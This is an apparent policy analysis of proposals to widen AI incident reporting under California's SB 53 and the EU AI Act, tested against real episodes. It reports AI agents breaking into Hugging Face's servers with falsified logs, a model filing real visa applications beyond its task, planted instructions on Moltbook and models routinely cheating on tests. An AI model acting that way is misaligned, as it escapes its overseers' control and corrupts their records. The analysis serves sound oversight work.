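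The remaining objection is that wider duties would flood the authorities. The Commission's draft excludes minor breaches of fundamental rights for this reason, because officials would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Next Web reported in August that the EU unit with the new enforcement powers had only 36 people. If each of the 2,000 warehouses reported its own loss, there would be about 56 reports for every member of staff, and the household version would produce two million reports in total.

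The objection is strong against a duty on deployers but much weaker against a duty on developers, since grouped reports from A and B would give the AI Office only two documents to read. A filter against trivial reports also doesn't have to exclude diffused harm. The Commission's filter for fundamental rights is based on the scale of the interference, and a similar filter for property would exclude a single household's $600 loss but include the losses of two million households.

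## Proposed changes, tested against the episodes

Most proposals to widen incident reporting came after the break-in at Hugging Face and would cover that case well, but fewer would help when many deployers run the agents.

### Three ways to widen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious conduct, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. A duty to monitor would help developers discover events they now miss, but it wouldn't by itself make those events reportable. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic took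 about three months to find its earliest case.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. That includes unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also give an agency limited power to refine the rules, because which information is most useful will change over time.

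Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes to the law. One aim was to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In a November report, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended expanded incident reporting, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That announcement does not define the added incidents, so the table uses the September wording.

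The table also assumes that developers would have to report whatever OpenAI's proposed monitoring found. All the results are inferences.

| Episode | OpenAI's request | Newsom's order | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | No | No | No |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | No: Claude was already on the market | No: the attackers kept control | Yes: advanced hacking ability |
| Moltbook's exposed database | No | No | No |
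| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | No | Possibly, if an agent carried out the theft | Possibly, if an agent carried out the theft |
| Instructions planted on Moltbook | No | Only if an agent obeyed them | Only if an agent obeyed them |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | No | Doubtful: the operator could still stop the agent | Possibly: the attack was unexpected |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
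| German website | Arguable: the agents gained write access, but the notes were public | Probably | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably: the agents ran code on another service's servers | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | Yes | Arguable: did Anthropic lose control? | Yes |

The proposals differ most on the GTG-1002 campaign. SB 53 excludes it because humans supervised the agents, and a new loss-of-control category would not change that. Under Arnold and Llerena's criteria, which don't depend on who was in charge, Anthropic would have had to report what its model could do without first working out what the victims had lost.

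The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are hard to classify under Newsom's order, because it is unclear whether a model is out of control when it goes where a faulty test setup lets it go. Arnold and Llerena consider loss of control and deception difficult to prove. Under their proposal, either one would be enough to make an incident reportable, but an incident could be reportable without either.

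A more recent case shows how narrow OpenAI's wording is, though it involved no known interaction between agents. In October, Anthropic disclosed a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model did not break into any system and, as far as is known, saw nothing confidential, so OpenAI's wording would probably not cover the case. Arnold and Llerena's wording would cover it because nobody expected the model to file real applications.

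### Costs and objections

OpenAI says its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't afford to comply.

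This is a good objection to a monitoring duty that covers start-ups, but it is much weaker if California limits the duty to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It also applies less to a duty to report what a company already knows.

The word "unexpected" creates a different problem. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Routine cheating is no longer unexpected, so developers could stop reporting it just as it became common. A developer could also list every kind of misbehaviour it can imagine before releasing a model, then claim that none of it was unexpected. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will become less important to report once people understand them. But under their proposal an agency could write the criteria, so companies would not decide alone which events those are.

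To limit the burden, they also suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically and combine and anonymise their reports. A broad duty would ask for little detail, while the law would keep its narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. But combining and anonymising reports would make it harder to connect two companies' accounts of an event in which their agents interacted.

### 48 hours instead of 15 days

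The November report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would be shorter than the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. Industry groups had already objected that 15 days might be too short.

In the Hugging Face case, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to an internal service. If that access had been reportable, the shorter 48-hour deadline would have expired on 29 June, 12 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after they did. But the staff on call let the evaluation continue, so it is far from certain that anyone would have recognised the alert as an incident.

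Arnold and Llerena favour slower reporting for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, so that a company can deal with the problem first. They would keep short deadlines for the most severe incidents. Where a full report would interfere with the response, the company would send a simple notice and follow up later. This seems workable under a 48-hour limit, since SB 53 requires only a short statement.

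A fast report does not settle who investigates. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The evidence of falsified logs in the Hugging Face case became known because OpenAI invited outsiders in. Arnold and Llerena would give the authorities the power to investigate. Under the November report's proposal, Cal OES would investigate after every emergency order to shut down a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. On that description, there would be no such investigation if a company stopped its own agents before the state ordered it to.

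### What lawmakers have done so far

California's recommendations are not binding unless the legislature turns them into law. CalMatters reports that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package in the next session at a hearing on 27 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January.

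In 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. As he describes them, neither bill changes what counts as a critical safety incident. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company responsible for its agents' attacks, which is a separate issue from whether it had to report them.

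The federal government has moved toward incident reporting without a statute. Hoefer recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies published incident practices the next day, but these are voluntary.

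A federal process could eventually replace reports to California. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but breaking its requirements would then violate SB 53. Developers would therefore have little reason to choose a federal standard with a broader definition of an incident.

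### The yearly review of SB 53

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The California State Assembly analysis describes the department's role as advising on which entities the law covers. The department cannot change the definitions itself, and the legislature can amend any part of the law without waiting for its advice.

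The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A computing threshold makes coverage fairly predictable for developers, because a company can estimate the computation before training starts.

Lowering the threshold would not make any of the ten episodes reportable. Even if it were lowered to the European level, Truth Terminal's model would probably still be too small, and promoting a token would still not be listed conduct. Other episodes lack the required harm or conduct, regardless of model size. A lower threshold could still help when agents from different developers interact, because more of those developers would have a duty to report.

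The review could also lead to a higher threshold. Under the law, the definition is meant to apply to models "at the frontier" of AI development, and that frontier keeps moving. If the threshold rose with it, older models would no longer be covered while thousands of deployers were still using them.

### What Cal OES's first annual report can reveal

Each year from January 2027, Cal OES must send an anonymised report to the legislature and the governor. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

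A total of zero would mean either that OpenAI had not reported the Hugging Face break-in or that Cal OES had not treated what OpenAI reported as a critical safety incident. A total of one or two would lead readers to make guesses about OpenAI and Anthropic that they could not confirm from the report.

A breakdown by category would be more useful, though the law does not require one. If the report counted an incident under "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", that would suggest that Cal OES accepts the broad reading of that category, since no known event in 2026 came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An incident in the deception category would suggest that the office had found a materially increased catastrophic risk.

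The report is unlikely to reveal much about groups of agents, because Cal OES does not have to ask on its form how many agents took part, and events outside the definition may not appear. Legislators may see the incident reports themselves, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these too may be redacted to protect trade secrets.

The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on what employees have disclosed. If employees disclosed many more problems than their companies reported, that would be some evidence that the companies were interpreting the definition narrowly. The November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who could add to this evidence.

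### Proposals for agents that many deployers run

The three proposals for SB 53 all depend on a developer seeing what happened, so they help mainly with single-developer collectives. Other proposals try to collect information from more than one source.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the European Commission's guidance on Article 73 to state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and to include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm. These changes would not make any of the ten episodes reportable, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The same ideas could help with cases of many small property losses if the Commission applied them to general-purpose models. But guidance cannot add a fifth harm to the four in Article 3(49), and adding up small losses could overwhelm the AI Office with reports.

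The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked components that together serve one high-risk purpose as a single AI system, according to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Five agents that jointly screen job applicants for one employer would count as one system. The draft does not cover separately controlled agents that only interact.

Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI, proposes three measures for such agents:

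- standards for verifiable agent identifiers and for logs that work across companies;
- guidance on joint investigations, including what providers should share and when the AI Office should coordinate them;
- a way for researchers, civil society and users to notify the authorities of suspected multi-agent incidents.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also argue for independent reporting, particularly on open models and deployed agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would hold logs of such an attack.

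A legislature could also require platforms or deployers to report incidents. The table shows how these measures would apply to the agents on Moltbook and OpenClaw, and to the hypothetical case in which 2,000 warehouse companies lose $1.2 billion.

| Measure | Moltbook and OpenClaw | The warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and shared logs | Could show which models obeyed planted instructions | Could show whether the practice spread from agent to agent |
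| Joint investigation | Would need someone to notice a problem first | A and B could combine their records of $540 million and $360 million in losses |
| Notifications from outsiders | Security companies could report the malicious add-ons | Little help, because the agents' messages were private |
| Duty on platforms | Moltbook and ClawHub would report what they found | No help, unless a platform carried the messages |
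| Duty on deployers | Little help, because many owners were private users | Up to 2,000 reports, which someone would have to combine |

#### Identifiers and joint investigations

Identifiers work only if agents carry them. An OpenClaw owner who wanted to stay hidden, like the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, could probably remove its identifier. Identifiers would be more useful for the warehouses, whose owners had no reason to hide.

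Shared logs may not settle who caused the harm either. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30% of cases. Those figures predate the current models, but newer models also made mistakes reading the Hugging Face transcripts.

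Still, an experiment that Nugteren also cites gives a good reason to look at models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined Claude 3 Opus with a Llama 2 model, and the pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. This shows that two companies could each examine their own model and miss the problem, but the paper is about attackers who combine models on purpose, so it does not show how often this happens by accident.

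Joint investigations would also expose customers' messages and trade secrets to competitors unless an authority held the records. Nugteren recommends voluntary pilots before binding standards. That seems sensible for untested technology, but in the meantime a provider could refuse to take part.

#### Duties on platforms and deployers

A reporting duty on platforms would fill much of the gap in the Moltbook episode, since Moltbook's operator was best placed to find the open database. But the duty would be hard to define. The German website and RubyGems also became platforms for agents, though not by choice, and a broad duty would have required these victims to report. Limiting the duty to services that invite agents would exempt them, but agents could then move to services the rule doesn't cover. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned an internal package service into a message board.

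A duty on deployers would reach almost any kind of diffused harm, but it would also impose the greatest burden. Most reports would describe a small loss that meant little by itself, and many deployers would not know which model their software used. The reports would have to record a few standard facts, such as the time, the software and the kind of harm, so that an authority could search for clusters by computer. Officials would then read only the reports in those clusters. This is a possible design that none of these authors has worked out, and it would still miss harm that deployers did not notice.

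Public databases already do some of this, but the OECD's overlapping entries for the German website show how counts can go wrong. An authority that merged reports automatically could also count one event twice or combine two unrelated events.

Someone would therefore have to sort the reports well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's system for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Neither recommendation would make any of the ten episodes reportable without a wider definition. But if California widened its definition without improving how it sorts reports, it could easily miss the few that belonged together.
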